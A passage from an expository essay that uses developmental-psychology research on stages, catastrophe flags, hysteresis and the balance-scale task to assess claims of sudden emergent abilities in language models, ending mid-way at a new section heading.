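where a is ability. A learner with an ability of −6 is right 0.25% of the time, one with an ability of 0 is right half the time, and one with an ability of 6 is right 99.75% of the time.

| Score | Share of learners |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 32% |
| 10–30% | 11% |
| 30–50% | 7% |
| 50–70% | 7% |
| 70–90% | 11% |
| 90–100% | 32% |

Nearly two thirds of the learners score below 10% or above 90% because the curve is flat at both ends. Moving from an ability of −6 to −3 raises the score by less than 5 percentage points, while moving from −1 to 1 raises it by 46. With a large enough sample, the dip test would correctly detect two peaks in the scores. Yet abilities near zero are as common as any others, and nothing in the example makes them unstable.

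The number of peaks depends on the scale. A continuous rescaling can create a peak by squeezing many learners into a narrow range of scores, although it can't create a break in a curve. The Santa Fe Institute book raises this dependence on scale as a problem for a method of fitting catastrophe models.

This example can explain two peaks in accuracy more easily than two peaks in loss. If we score the same learners by the negative logarithm of their chance of success, the best ones still cluster near zero, but the weakest third spread out almost evenly between about 2.3 and 6, and the lower peak disappears. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found in loss are therefore stronger evidence of two kinds of learner than those in accuracy. They are not proof, because some uneven but single-peaked spreads of ability can also produce two peaks in loss.

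Fast growth can also produce two groups. Suppose every child passes smoothly through all levels of conservation in two weeks, sometime between their fifth and seventh birthdays. On any day in those two years, only about 2% of the children would be partway through. A psychologist would find one group that had not started and another that had finished, even though each child had grown continuously. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore treat two peaks as necessary but not sufficient for a discontinuity in conservation.

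Training runs could split in the same way if they all learned an ability quickly but at different times, and the failed runs just hadn't learned it yet. Zhao and colleagues trained their counting and addition models until they converged on problems of familiar lengths, which makes this explanation less likely. It remains possible because success on new examples can come very late, as in grokking. Testing the failed runs after much longer training would help show whether failure is stable.

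### Whether a new last layer makes a new model

The 80 copies in the MMLU experiment shared the same pretraining and, at first, every weight outside the two reset layers. They were therefore not independent models, and the experiment could not show differences that arise during pretraining.

Such differences can be large. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) covers copies of the language model BERT that were pretrained with different seeds. In one experiment, the researchers trained each copy further in five separate runs and measured its gender bias. The averages for the different copies had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed had made no difference. Zhao and colleagues started from one pretrained model, so they may have underestimated how much independent models vary.

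The shortcut could also have exaggerated the split. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues finetuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the seed (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020). On small datasets, many runs broke down partway through training. The Qwen copies near 0% might similarly have failed to recover from having their last layers replaced, which would be weak evidence of how models first acquire abilities.

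Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against a general breakdown, since the copies' training loss formed a single smooth peak. But the copies were trained mostly on news, so a copy could have recovered its ability to predict ordinary text without relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

Runs that are independent from the start usually look much more alike on benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

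These results make it unlikely that language models commonly divide into good and bad ones overall, but neither comparison was designed to find two groups on a particular skill. If a fifth of runs lacked an ability, a comparison of three runs would miss the split about half the time. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. If five of ten runs scored 0% and the other five 100%, every run would be only about one standard deviation from the average, so none would count as an outlier. On several of the harder benchmarks, all the models were still guessing, so those results can't show whether some runs learn the skill and others don't.

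*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined individual skills in what appear to be the same 50 Pythia runs. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded. The successful runs learned it at different times. These results support the claim that success can depend on the seed, and they don't rely on replacing any layers. However, the study mainly used one prompt per skill, and ten runs per size are too few to measure a success rate precisely.

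The same models can look alike on a benchmark and differ on a particular skill because a benchmark score combines many questions, and two runs can get nearly the same total by answering different ones correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

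## Tests for a true discontinuity, and the neural network that passed them

Sudden jumps and two-peaked score distributions are also consistent with fast continuous growth, so van der Maas and Molenaar turned to catastrophe theory for further predictions that could identify a discontinuity. The theory describes mathematically how a system can jump even though everything acting on it changes gradually. Its best-known prediction is hysteresis, in which the system jumps up at one value of a condition and back down at another. Psychologists looked for hysteresis in children, and two of them later produced it in a small neural network that they believed was changing continuously.

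### The cusp model

Imagine a ball that rolls downhill until it comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. In the cusp model, the height of the landscape at position X is

V = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX

where X is the learner's behaviour, such as a conservation score measured from the middle of the scale, and a and b are two conditions that change slowly. The ball can rest only where the ground is level, which means that

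X³ − aX − b = 0

If a is zero or negative, this equation has exactly one solution for each value of b. The landscape has a single valley, and the ball moves smoothly with it as b changes. If a is positive, the equation has three solutions over a range of b, which are two valleys and the hilltop between them. The ball can stay in either valley, but the slightest push would send it off the hilltop.

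Suppose a is 3. When b is 0, the valleys are at X = −1.73 and X = 1.73. The ball starts in the valley at X = −1.73, which gets shallower as b rises. At b = 2 the equation becomes (X + 1)²(X − 2) = 0, so the valley and the hilltop meet at X = −1 and vanish. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) call this a fold bifurcation in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*. The ball then rolls to the only valley left, at X = 2. When b falls again, the ball stays in that valley until it vanishes at b = −2, and X drops from 1 to −2.

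| b | X while b rises | X while b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then −2.00 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Between b = −2 and b = 2, the ball's position depends on its history as well as on a and b. Steep curves like the Rasch curve lack this property. Every part of the landscape changes smoothly, and Van der Maas and Molenaar stress that the model has no jump built into it, unlike a formula that switches at a threshold.

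For conservation, they proposed two opposing conditions, the child's cognitive capacity and how misleading the glasses look. If both are weak, the child will guess. If only one is strong, it decides the answer. If both are strong, the child could settle into either answer, and a small change could switch her from one to the other. They called this choice of conditions preliminary and had no direct evidence for the role of capacity.

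### Eight flags

Catastrophe theory implies eight observable signs of a transition like this, the catastrophe flags.

| Flag | What happens around the transition | Can fast continuous growth produce it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | A small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour | Yes |
| Bimodality | Scores form two groups | Yes |
| Inaccessibility | No learner settles at the scores in between | No, but it can make those scores rare |
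| Hysteresis | The switch up and the switch back happen at different values of a condition | No |
| Divergence | Two learners who start almost alike, and whose conditions change in almost the same way, end in different states | No |
| Anomalous variance | Scores or strategies fluctuate unusually widely | Sometimes |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance causes large swings | Sometimes |
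| Critical slowing down | The learner takes unusually long to recover from a disturbance | Sometimes |

Van der Maas and Molenaar say that only two of the eight flags, the sudden jump and bimodality, are hard to tell apart from acceleration. This seems to overstate how well the last three flags distinguish a discontinuity from acceleration. Van der Maas and Molenaar also note that three of the eight can occur where there is only one stable state, and the mathematics suggests that these are the last three.

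Suppose the ball rolls at a speed equal to the slope. With a = 3, the ball in the lower valley takes about five times as long to recover from a small push at b = 1.9 as at b = 0, which could warn of the coming jump. But at a = −0.1 and b = 0, recovery is about twelve times slower than at b = 1.9 in the first case, although there is only one valley and X rises continuously through this point. Slow recovery shows that the valley floor is nearly flat, which can happen without the valley disappearing.

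Anomalous variance is also hard to interpret when a test consists of right-or-wrong items. On six such items, a child with a 50% chance of getting each one right has a score variance of 1.5, about five times that of a child with a 95% chance. Scores therefore fluctuate more in the middle of any transition, even a smooth one. Van der Maas and Molenaar knew this and tried other measures in their longitudinal study. When they repeated four items at the end of a session, children in transition contradicted themselves, but children who guessed or used irrelevant strategies did so more often.

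Hysteresis is therefore strong evidence, but it can be hard to see even in a system that has it, because random disturbances may knock the ball over the hilltop before its valley vanishes. If the disturbances are strong enough, the ball nearly always ends up in the deeper valley and switches at about b = 0 in both directions. Psychologists call this the Maxwell pattern. This pattern doesn't count as a flag, because a learner with one stable state would also switch at the same point in both directions.

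### Rolling clay and pouring water

Van der Maas and Molenaar first tested 65 children for hysteresis in the conservation of weight. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, lengthened it to 20, 40 and 80 cm, and then shortened it in the same steps. At each length, the child judged whether the sausage was heavier than a standard ball, lighter, or the same weight. A longer sausage should be more misleading, so a child with two stable ways of answering should change her answer at one length as the sausage gets longer and change it back at a shorter length as the sausage gets shorter.

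Forty-three children answered correctly at every length, and four gave the same wrong answer throughout. Eight of the other 18, some of whom took the test more than once, produced 11 patterns that the researchers could classify as hysteresis or a jump. In only two of these, the child switched back at a shorter length than she had first switched at, as the cusp model predicts. In five, she switched back at a longer length, the opposite of the prediction. The other four were one Maxwell pattern and three single jumps. Children who answered unreliably around some length would switch back at a longer length about as often as at a shorter one, so this looks more like noise than hysteresis. The researchers called the results "not conclusive".

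They also gave a computer version with water to 80 children from the longitudinal study. Four showed hysteresis and two showed a jump. One of these six answered as a nonconserver in every session before the test and as a conserver in every session after it, so the test may have caused the change.

Piaget had used a similar procedure, in which the experimenter argued for the opposite answer after a child responded. In the cusp model, a child with only one stable state should return to her original answer, while a child with two might switch and keep the new answer until someone argued her out of it. But a child may also switch because she wants to agree with an adult.

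### The balance scale

Piaget's balance scale allowed a better test of hysteresis because psychologists could strengthen and weaken a cue in small, regular steps. The child sees a beam with weights on pegs on either side of the centre, and a pin holds the beam still. She predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level when the pin is removed.

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. With Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. With Rule II, the child also compares distance from the centre, but only when the weights are equal. With Rule III, the child always considers both and guesses when they conflict. With Rule IV, which is correct, the child multiplies the number of weights by their distance on each side and compares the results.

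| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 2 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 3 | Level | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right |

The problem in the middle row is a distance item, the type that separates Rule I from Rule II. Most of the dispute is about the change between these two rules.

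### A network without rules

In 1989 James McClelland built a small neural network that learned the task without containing any rules. Schapiro and McClelland describe how it worked in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. Twenty input units, representing the possible numbers of weights and their distances, sent signals to four middle units, two for weight and two for distance. These sent signals to two output units, one for each side of the beam. The researchers counted the answer as "left" if the left output was above 2/3, "right" if it was below 1/3, and "level" otherwise.

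The network trained on all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one to five distances on each side. McClelland added nine extra copies of every problem in which the two distances were equal, so that the network would learn about weight first, as children seem to. After each answer, training changed the connections slightly to reduce the error. The network went from ignoring distance to using it, although no step in its training replaced one rule with another.

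Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar repeated McClelland's simulations and applied tests from catastrophe theory in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996). They found no qualitative transitions between rules in the network, according to *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007). If children did make such transitions, the network was a poor model of them.

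### Moving the weights out and back

Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas then tested the children in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). Their first experiment gave a paper test to 314 children aged 6 to 10. In the part designed to find hysteresis, every item had two weights on each side. The left pair stayed on the first peg, while the right pair moved one peg at a time from the second peg to the sixth and back, so the difference in distance rose from 1 to 5 and fell to 1 again. The researchers expected a large difference to draw some children's attention to distance for the first time.

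The table gives an example of each pattern (1 is a correct answer, 0 a wrong one) and the number of children who showed that type of pattern.

| Difference in distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Sudden jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Maxwell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

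Of the other children, 100 were wrong throughout, 102 were right throughout, 50 had irregular patterns, and 18 left gaps in their answers. As a control, the children answered a series in which the distances stayed the same and the weights faded from black to white and back. No child showed hysteresis in that series, and only nine showed a jump.

Jansen and van der Maas looked for five flags and found four: bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and sudden jumps. For example, most children got either all or none of six distance items right. They did not find the fifth flag, divergence. They had expected the two groups to be further apart with five weights on each side than with one, because more weights should make weight more salient, but the scores hardly differed. They concluded that the four flags strongly supported a discontinuity, and they reported the same four in a second experiment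 with 302 children.

The individual patterns are weaker evidence than the count of flags suggests. Half of the 26 children with a sudden jump got only the first item wrong. Three of the seven with hysteresis switched back one step later than a Maxwell pattern would require, so a single slip could have made a Maxwell pattern look like hysteresis. If slips were the cause, about as many children should have switched back a step too early. The published counts group such children with the other irregular cases, 50 in all, so readers can't check this.

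The control series doesn't rule out simple persistence either. A child who tends to repeat her last answer will say "level" for too long as the distance grows and "right" for too long as it shrinks, which is hysteresis. On the control series, where the distance never changed, she would give the same answer throughout.

Jansen and colleagues later found that children learn from items like these. They tested 420 children, some of whom saw distance items with growing differences. Among the Rule I users who saw these items, an estimated 46% used Rule II right afterwards, whether or not they had been shown the correct answers. The figure was 6% in a control group that saw no correct answers. Of the 35 children in the whole study who had moved from Rule I to Rule II, 29 still used Rule II two weeks later. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so differences between classes may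 have affected the comparison. But if children learn during the test, a correct answer on the way back may reflect learning since the way out rather than two stable states that existed all along.

### Adding noise and attention

In 2009 Schapiro and McClelland gave the original network nearly the same items that the children had been given. They trained it ten times from different starting points and tested it after each of 56 rounds of training, treating each of the 560 test sessions as one child. The scores had two peaks, in the same places as the children's. The network showed no hysteresis and no sudden jump, but 91 sessions (16%) showed the Maxwell pattern.

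The network could not have shown hysteresis, because signals ran only from input to output and the researchers kept its connections fixed during the test. A difference of three pegs therefore produced the same answer on the way out as on the way back. The two peaks arose because the network's answer switched abruptly when a smoothly changing output crossed 1/3 or 2/3.

Schapiro and McClelland then made two additions. They put a small amount of random noise into the signals during the test, and they let the network's attention to weight and to distance change from one item to the next. The output of each middle unit was

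1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍˢ)

where s is the total signal reaching the unit and g, the gain, sets how strongly the unit responds. One gain applied to both weight units and another to both distance units. Both started at 1 in every session.

After each item, the program compared the network's outputs with the values for the answer the network had just given. For example, outputs of 0.83 and 0.21 counted as "left", which corresponds to 1 and 0. The program then adjusted both gains to bring the outputs closer to 1 and 0, without any feedback on whether "left" was correct. This made the outputs more definite, whatever the answer had been.

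A simplified example shows how this produces the three patterns. Suppose a network uses distance only when the gain times the difference in distance is at least 3. With a gain of 1, it first answers correctly when the difference rises to 3. If the gain stays at 1 as the difference falls again, the network fails below 3, which is the Maxwell pattern. If its own answers have raised the gain to 1.6, it is still correct at 2 but not at 1, which is hysteresis. If they have raised the gain to 3, it is correct all the way back, which looks like a sudden jump. Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas (2003), in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task*, had already obtained the same patterns from a model with explicit rules, in which using distance once made it easier to retrieve the next time.

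Schapiro and McClelland tested 30 of the extended networks in 1,680 sessions.

| Pattern | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Like the children, the extended network also had two peaks, improved between a pretest and a posttest, and did not show divergence. The researchers tried several settings for the noise and attention and kept the ones that best fitted the children's data, so the close match in the percentages is less striking. It matters more that such a simple change could produce hysteresis at all.

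### Whether the network really switched

Schapiro and McClelland concluded that gradual changes can produce all four flags, and that most children probably change gradually too. The network contained no rules, and in 27 of its 34 cases of hysteresis it switched back only one step late. When its score rose from one point on the pretest, it usually reached two or three points on the posttest, between the scores expected from Rule I and Rule II.

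This last comparison doesn't favour the network as clearly as they suggest. Of 54 children who started at one point and improved, 23 (43%) went straight to four or five. The network did this in 7 of 65 sessions (11%). Middle scores also don't prove partial sensitivity to distance. Jansen and van der Maas estimated that Rule II users got each distance item right 84% of the time on the posttest, and the weight item 95% of the time. At those rates, only about 56% of such children would get all four of these items right, and many of the others would get a middle score through slips alone.

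The additions also arguably turned the network into a system that can really switch. After the network answered that one side would go down, the adjustment tended to make distance count for more on the next item, and after it answered "level", for less. Each answer thus made the same answer more likely next time, and a loop like this can create two stable states where there was one.

In the cusp model, gradual processes cause sudden jumps, so finding gradual processes inside a learner doesn't rule out a true discontinuity. Raijmakers and Molenaar give the example of a model of growing nerve cells that excite and inhibit one another. As the connections between the cells gradually grow, the average activity suddenly rises. They wrote in 2004 that, as far as they knew, no network model of a developmental transition worked this way, and that it would be extremely difficult to build one that learned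 a realistic task.

But a loop doesn't guarantee two stable states. In the simplified example, the gain might rise with practice and stay up, which is ordinary learning. One test would be to give the same distance item many times to two copies of the network, one starting with a high gain for distance and the other with a low one. If both ended up with the same answer, there would be only one stable state, and the hysteresis would be a temporary after-effect. If they continued to differ, the network would have two stable states. Schapiro and McClelland reported no such test and argued mainly from the small size of the effects, so they haven't shown that the network was free of discontinuities.

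Their stronger result is that hysteresis in a test is not evidence of discrete rules. They also tried a version in which the network adjusted its connections, instead of its attention, to match its own answers. It too produced hysteresis and sudden jumps, but its scores then got worse. All the items in the hysteresis series had the greater distance on the same side, and the network had become biased towards that side. This bias, not a new understanding of balance, produced the hysteresis and jumps.

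Even if the extended network switched between two states, it did so within a test session, while the connections that stored everything it had learned in training stayed fixed. A switch in how a learner answers is therefore weak evidence about whether its knowledge built up gradually or suddenly.

### Whether the groups were there to find

The two sides also disagreed about how to sort children into rules. Siegler had assigned a child to a rule if enough of her answers matched it, but how many were enough was arbitrary. Jansen and van der Maas addressed this in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). Latent class analysis assumes that every child belongs to one of a few hidden groups and that each group has its own chance of giving each answer. It is close to the mixture models for test scores, but it uses the whole pattern of answers. The chance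 of a particular pattern is

P(pattern) = Σ (share of children in the group × chance of each answer in that group, multiplied together)

where the sum runs over all the groups. A program estimates the shares and the chances, and researchers compare models with different numbers of groups.

Schapiro and McClelland objected that this method presupposes discrete groups, which is the point in dispute. Suppose half the children use Rule I and get distance items right 5% of the time, while the other half use Rule II and get them right 90% of the time. If a child gets two out of three right, the analysis gives a 97% chance that she uses Rule II and made a slip. It can't represent her as partly sensitive to distance unless someone adds another group for such children.

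The results can also depend on how researchers define the groups. In the 2001 experiment, Jansen and van der Maas used three groups for the pretest and four for the posttest. The share of Rule II users seemed to fall from 39% to 32%, although scores had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the pretest groups to both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50%. With the posttest groups, it rose from 24% to 32%.

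A similar argument had taken place two years earlier. *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues, 2007) applied latent class analysis to another type of network, which adds units as it learns. It found some of the rules children use and others that no one had seen in people. *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* (Shultz and Takane, 2007) replied that the method tends to find small, unreliable groups and that researchers should discount them.

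The Amsterdam group replied the same year with *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, 2007). They reported simulations in which the method reliably detected small groups. They also pointed out that Siegler's scoring amounts to a very restricted latent class analysis, so critics who preferred his scoring still assumed that there were groups. This is a good defence against Shultz and Takane, but it does not show that the groups exist.

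A later study from Amsterdam came closer to testing that. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, fitted a model that needs no groups. It gives each child a score for each problem,

θ = αw + (1 − α)d

where w is the difference in the number of weights, d is the difference in distance, and α is how much the child relies on weight. She predicts that a side will go down if θ favours it by more than a personal threshold, and otherwise that the beam will stay level. If children differed only by degrees, one would expect the values of α to form a single peak.

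Among 779 children who took a paper test, they did not. For 277 of them (36%), α was 1, which means that distance had no effect on their answers to problems where weight and distance conflicted. Most of the other children had an α around 0.5, and a few had an α of 0. On the same data, a model with fixed rules also fitted better than a hybrid in which the size of the differences could affect answers within each group. Latent class analysis did not create the peak at 1, since α could take any value from 0 to 1. The peak may still look sharper than it is, because a child with an α of 0.9 would answer many problems exactly as if it were 1.

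The researchers got different results from an online game with a 20-second limit, rewards and immediate feedback. Only about 4% of the children had an α of 1, and the hybrid model fitted better than the one with fixed rules. Many of these children had practised on hundreds of problems, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. Whether children seem to follow discrete rules evidently depends on how and when researchers test them.

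Van der Maas still defends the wider approach, writing in the *Epilogue* to his book on complex systems that catastrophe flags, together with a statistical method for fitting the cusp model, effectively address the major criticisms of catastrophe theory in the social sciences. The balance scale results suggest a more limited role for the flags. They can rule out some simple models, such as a network whose answers depend only on the current problem, but counting flags can't distinguish two stable states from learning or persistence during the test.

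### Looking for hysteresis in language models

A language model with fixed weights resembles McClelland's original network if each question comes in a fresh prompt. The order of the questions can't affect the answers, so the model can't show hysteresis. In one long conversation, however, the model's earlier answers become part of its input. If the questions got easier and then harder again, the model might keep giving the same kind of answer as before and produce the same patterns as the extended network. Those patterns would reflect how the model uses its context, not how it acquired the ability in training.

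Charts of scores against model size can't show hysteresis either, because no single model grows and then shrinks. To test for hysteresis in learning, researchers need a condition they can raise and lower within one training run, such as the share of arithmetic in the training text. Small networks that grok are also good for this test, because training them many times takes little compute.

Such a test would have to distinguish hysteresis from delay. If the share of arithmetic changes faster than the model can learn or forget, its score will lag in both directions and look like hysteresis. Repeating the run with slower changes would help, because an ordinary lag shrinks towards zero as the changes slow. If the model has two stable states, random disturbances in training may narrow the gap between the two switching points, but the score should still jump between levels.

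## Whether abilities arrive together and in a fixed order

To find a stage, researchers have to compare several abilities in the same learner and then check whether other learners acquire them in the same order. If a language model switched between two stable states when it learned to add, that alone would not be a stage, because everything else about the model could have stayed the same.

### What a stage adds to a jump

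Flavell examined the evidence for stages in *Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development* (1971), and Brainerd returned to the question in 1978. The debate centered on four criteria for a stage: related abilities arrive together, abilities appear in a fixed order, the change is abrupt, and the change is qualitative. A change is qualitative when the learner does something new instead of more of the same, as when a child stops judging an amount of water by its height.

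Brainerd was most willing to accept abilities arriving together and abruptly as evidence of stages. If many abilities appeared in a burst, with few appearing before or after, they would probably have a common cause. That cause could be internal, like the hormones that bring on the adolescent growth spurt, or external, like starting school, when children's language and arithmetic improve quickly. A change in a language model's training data or settings could have the same effect as starting school. However, Brainerd found that children acquired the abilities Piaget studied gradually rather than in bursts, some before the supposed age for the stage and others well after it.

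### Children who pass similar tasks years apart

Piaget expected some abilities to come later than others, so his theory could accommodate the gap of several years between conserving number and conserving weight. Results were harder to reconcile with his theory where he had predicted the order. He thought children built the concept of number out of two other abilities, sorting things into classes and arranging them in a series. In a standard test of classification, an experimenter shows a child six roses and four tulips and asks whether there are more roses or more flowers. Preschoolers say there are more roses. On Piaget's account, children should not conserve number long before they pass this test, but Gelman and Baillargeon report that most don't truly understand the flower problem until nine or ten, about three years after they conserve number.

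The order also varied between children. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a study that followed 38 children. Thirteen passed a test like the flower problem before they conserved amount, 12 passed it afterwards, and 13 passed both at the same time. In another study, a psychologist ranked classification tasks by difficulty, and only 27% of the children had results that fitted the ranking.

A high percentage would not have proved much either. Suppose 80% of children pass task A, 50% pass task B and 20% pass task C, and passing one task is unrelated to passing another. 80% of the children will still fit the order A, B, C, because few of them pass a harder task and fail an easier one. Researchers have to show that more children fit an order than differences in task difficulty alone would produce.

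It's also unclear what makes two tasks similar. In one of Piaget's problems, a snail moves left or right along a board, which can itself move left or right. Piaget described four operations: change nothing, reverse the snail, reverse the board, or reverse both. Any two of these in succession have the same effect as one of the four. He reported that children solve the problem only in adolescence, and he attributed their success to acquiring this structure. Brainerd replied that conservation of number has the same structure, since it involves two rows of tokens that can each become longer or shorter, yet children solve it years earlier. Two tasks can therefore have the same formal structure but require different abilities. Likewise, very different questions that a benchmark groups under "reasoning" may not require the same ability.

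Flavell still saw reasons to expect some abilities to arrive together. In *On Cognitive Development* (1982), he suggested that a child's limited capacity for processing information may stop any one ability from getting too far ahead of the rest. Such a general limit would make abilities improve at roughly the same time even if they shared no structure. In language models, the overall quality of next-token prediction could have a similar effect.

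### Orders that hold by logic

Everyone learns to add before learning to multiply. Multiplying 4 by 3 means adding up three fours, so any valid test of multiplication also tests addition. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence, in which the later skill consists of the earlier one plus something more. The order will hold in every culture, but it isn't evidence of stages, because no valid test could have shown a different order. If a child seemed able to multiply but not to add, Brainerd would conclude that one of the tests was wrong.

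Many of Piaget's sequences are at least partly of this kind. *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* (Fischer and Bullock, 1984) describes one that seems to hold quite generally, in which children first understand that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay, then that it doesn't change the weight, and then that it doesn't change the volume. But Brainerd pointed out that the weight test uses the same clay and also requires the child to understand a pan balance.

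Researchers sometimes order language models' abilities by when children develop them. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sort 14 kinds of ability into three layers, partly by when people develop them. The layers run from perception, attention and memory up to planning and moral reasoning. They don't claim that models follow the human order, and they describe models that do well on difficult reasoning tests but count unreliably. If a model passes a test of a supposedly later ability but fails a test of an earlier one, either the later ability doesn't require the earlier one or one of the tests is faulty.

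### Following a story before following beliefs

In a typical false-belief story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. To predict where David will look, a reader has to realise that he doesn't know Marta moved it. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked whether models can keep track of the facts of such a story before they can predict where a character like David will look.

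They tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models on 192 short passages. Half of the passages were true-belief versions, in which David sees the move. Each passage ended with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right place a higher probability than the other one.

Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters beat chance on the false-belief passages after the first stage of pretraining, and only when the last sentence included "thinks". Without that word, they scored below chance. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. Rivière and colleagues therefore focused on the 13-billion-parameter model and asked it four kinds of factual question.

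| Question about the story | Result in the 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Where was the object at the start? | Improved before false-belief performance |
| Where was it at the end? | Improved before false-belief performance |
| Who moved it? | Improved before false-belief performance |
| Who first put it in its place? | Failed throughout, favouring the person who moved it |

The answers to the two questions about people are weak evidence that the model followed the story, because a model that always names the person who moved the object will always get one right and the other wrong. The answers to the location questions are better evidence, because a model that always named the same place could not get both right. But the wording of those questions was close to the story's, so they may have been easier to answer by copying.

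Even if we accept the location results, the order is close to a measurement sequence, meaning one that follows from what the tests require. A reader who doesn't know where the wine was at first can't work out that David still thinks it is there. The exception to this order is more informative. In principle, the reader also has to know who put the wine in the garage, but the model got some false-belief passages right while getting that question wrong. By Brainerd's reasoning, either the question underestimates the model's ability or a model can pass the false-belief test without knowing who moved the wine.

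Other results support the second explanation. When the researchers asked where Marta thinks the wine is, the model favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine out of it herself. This preference was stronger when David had been away, as if the model had attributed his false belief to her. Late in pretraining, accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" fell suddenly while false-belief accuracy rose. A growing tendency to name the original place after the word "thinks" could explain both changes without any new understanding of beliefs.

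### Grammar before meaning in an artificial language

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) counts an ability as emergent only if the model improves on several tasks together and, at that point, learns some structure in its data that helps with all of them.

To test the idea, the researchers invented a language with sentences like "tall man slowly walked to small library". Its grammar sets the order of the parts of speech, and its type constraints determine which words can go together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. They trained a GPT-style transformer to write sentences freely, to unscramble sentences and to write sentences containing given words, and averaged the results over three seeds.

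| What the model learned | Approximate number of training steps | Change in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100 | Most sentences became grammatical |
| Which subjects, verbs and objects go together | 1,000 | From almost no valid combinations to all valid |
| Which descriptions fit which things | 10,000 | From about 15% valid towards 30–35% |

Soon after the change at 1,000 steps, the model also improved suddenly at unscrambling and at using given words. The size of the training updates was constant and the sentences were always new, so a change in the training schedule can't explain this. The loss on these tasks dropped too, which makes a scoring artifact unlikely. But every task required the model to write valid sentences in the same language, so learning which words go together would help with all of them. The result shows that one shared component can make scores jump on several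 tasks designed to share it.

Grammar also had to come before the type constraints. The program that checked the constraints first extracted the subject, object and properties from a sentence, so a jumble of words with no recognisable subject could not pass. Logic doesn't explain why the model learned about verbs before descriptions, though. Lubana and colleagues investigated this by changing the number of descriptive properties in the language. This hardly affected when the model learned about verbs, but the number of steps before the later rise in valid descriptions was proportional to the square root of the number of properties.

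They explain the square root with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into a network. Suppose the model has read that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk. These links connect "lawyer" to "stoic", so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. With few links, most words belong to small separate groups. A large connected group forms once the share of possible links that the model has seen passes about

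1 / √(EK)

where E is the number of things and K the number of properties. For one class, with 90 things and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. Past that point, the large group grows continuously from nothing. The theory therefore predicts a corner in the curve, not a discontinuity.

If the square-root rule held over a wide enough range, cutting the number of descriptive properties by a factor of 100 would move the rise from about step 10,000 to about step 1,000, which is when the model learns about verbs. The order would then depend on the vocabulary rather than on anything fixed in the model.

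The experiment also counts against a strict form of joint arrival. The point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, compared with 0.5 for producing valid descriptions. Quadrupling the properties would delay valid descriptions twofold but unscrambling eightfold, so two abilities that rely on the same structure would arrive further apart. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this difference yet.

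### Several measures of one sample of text

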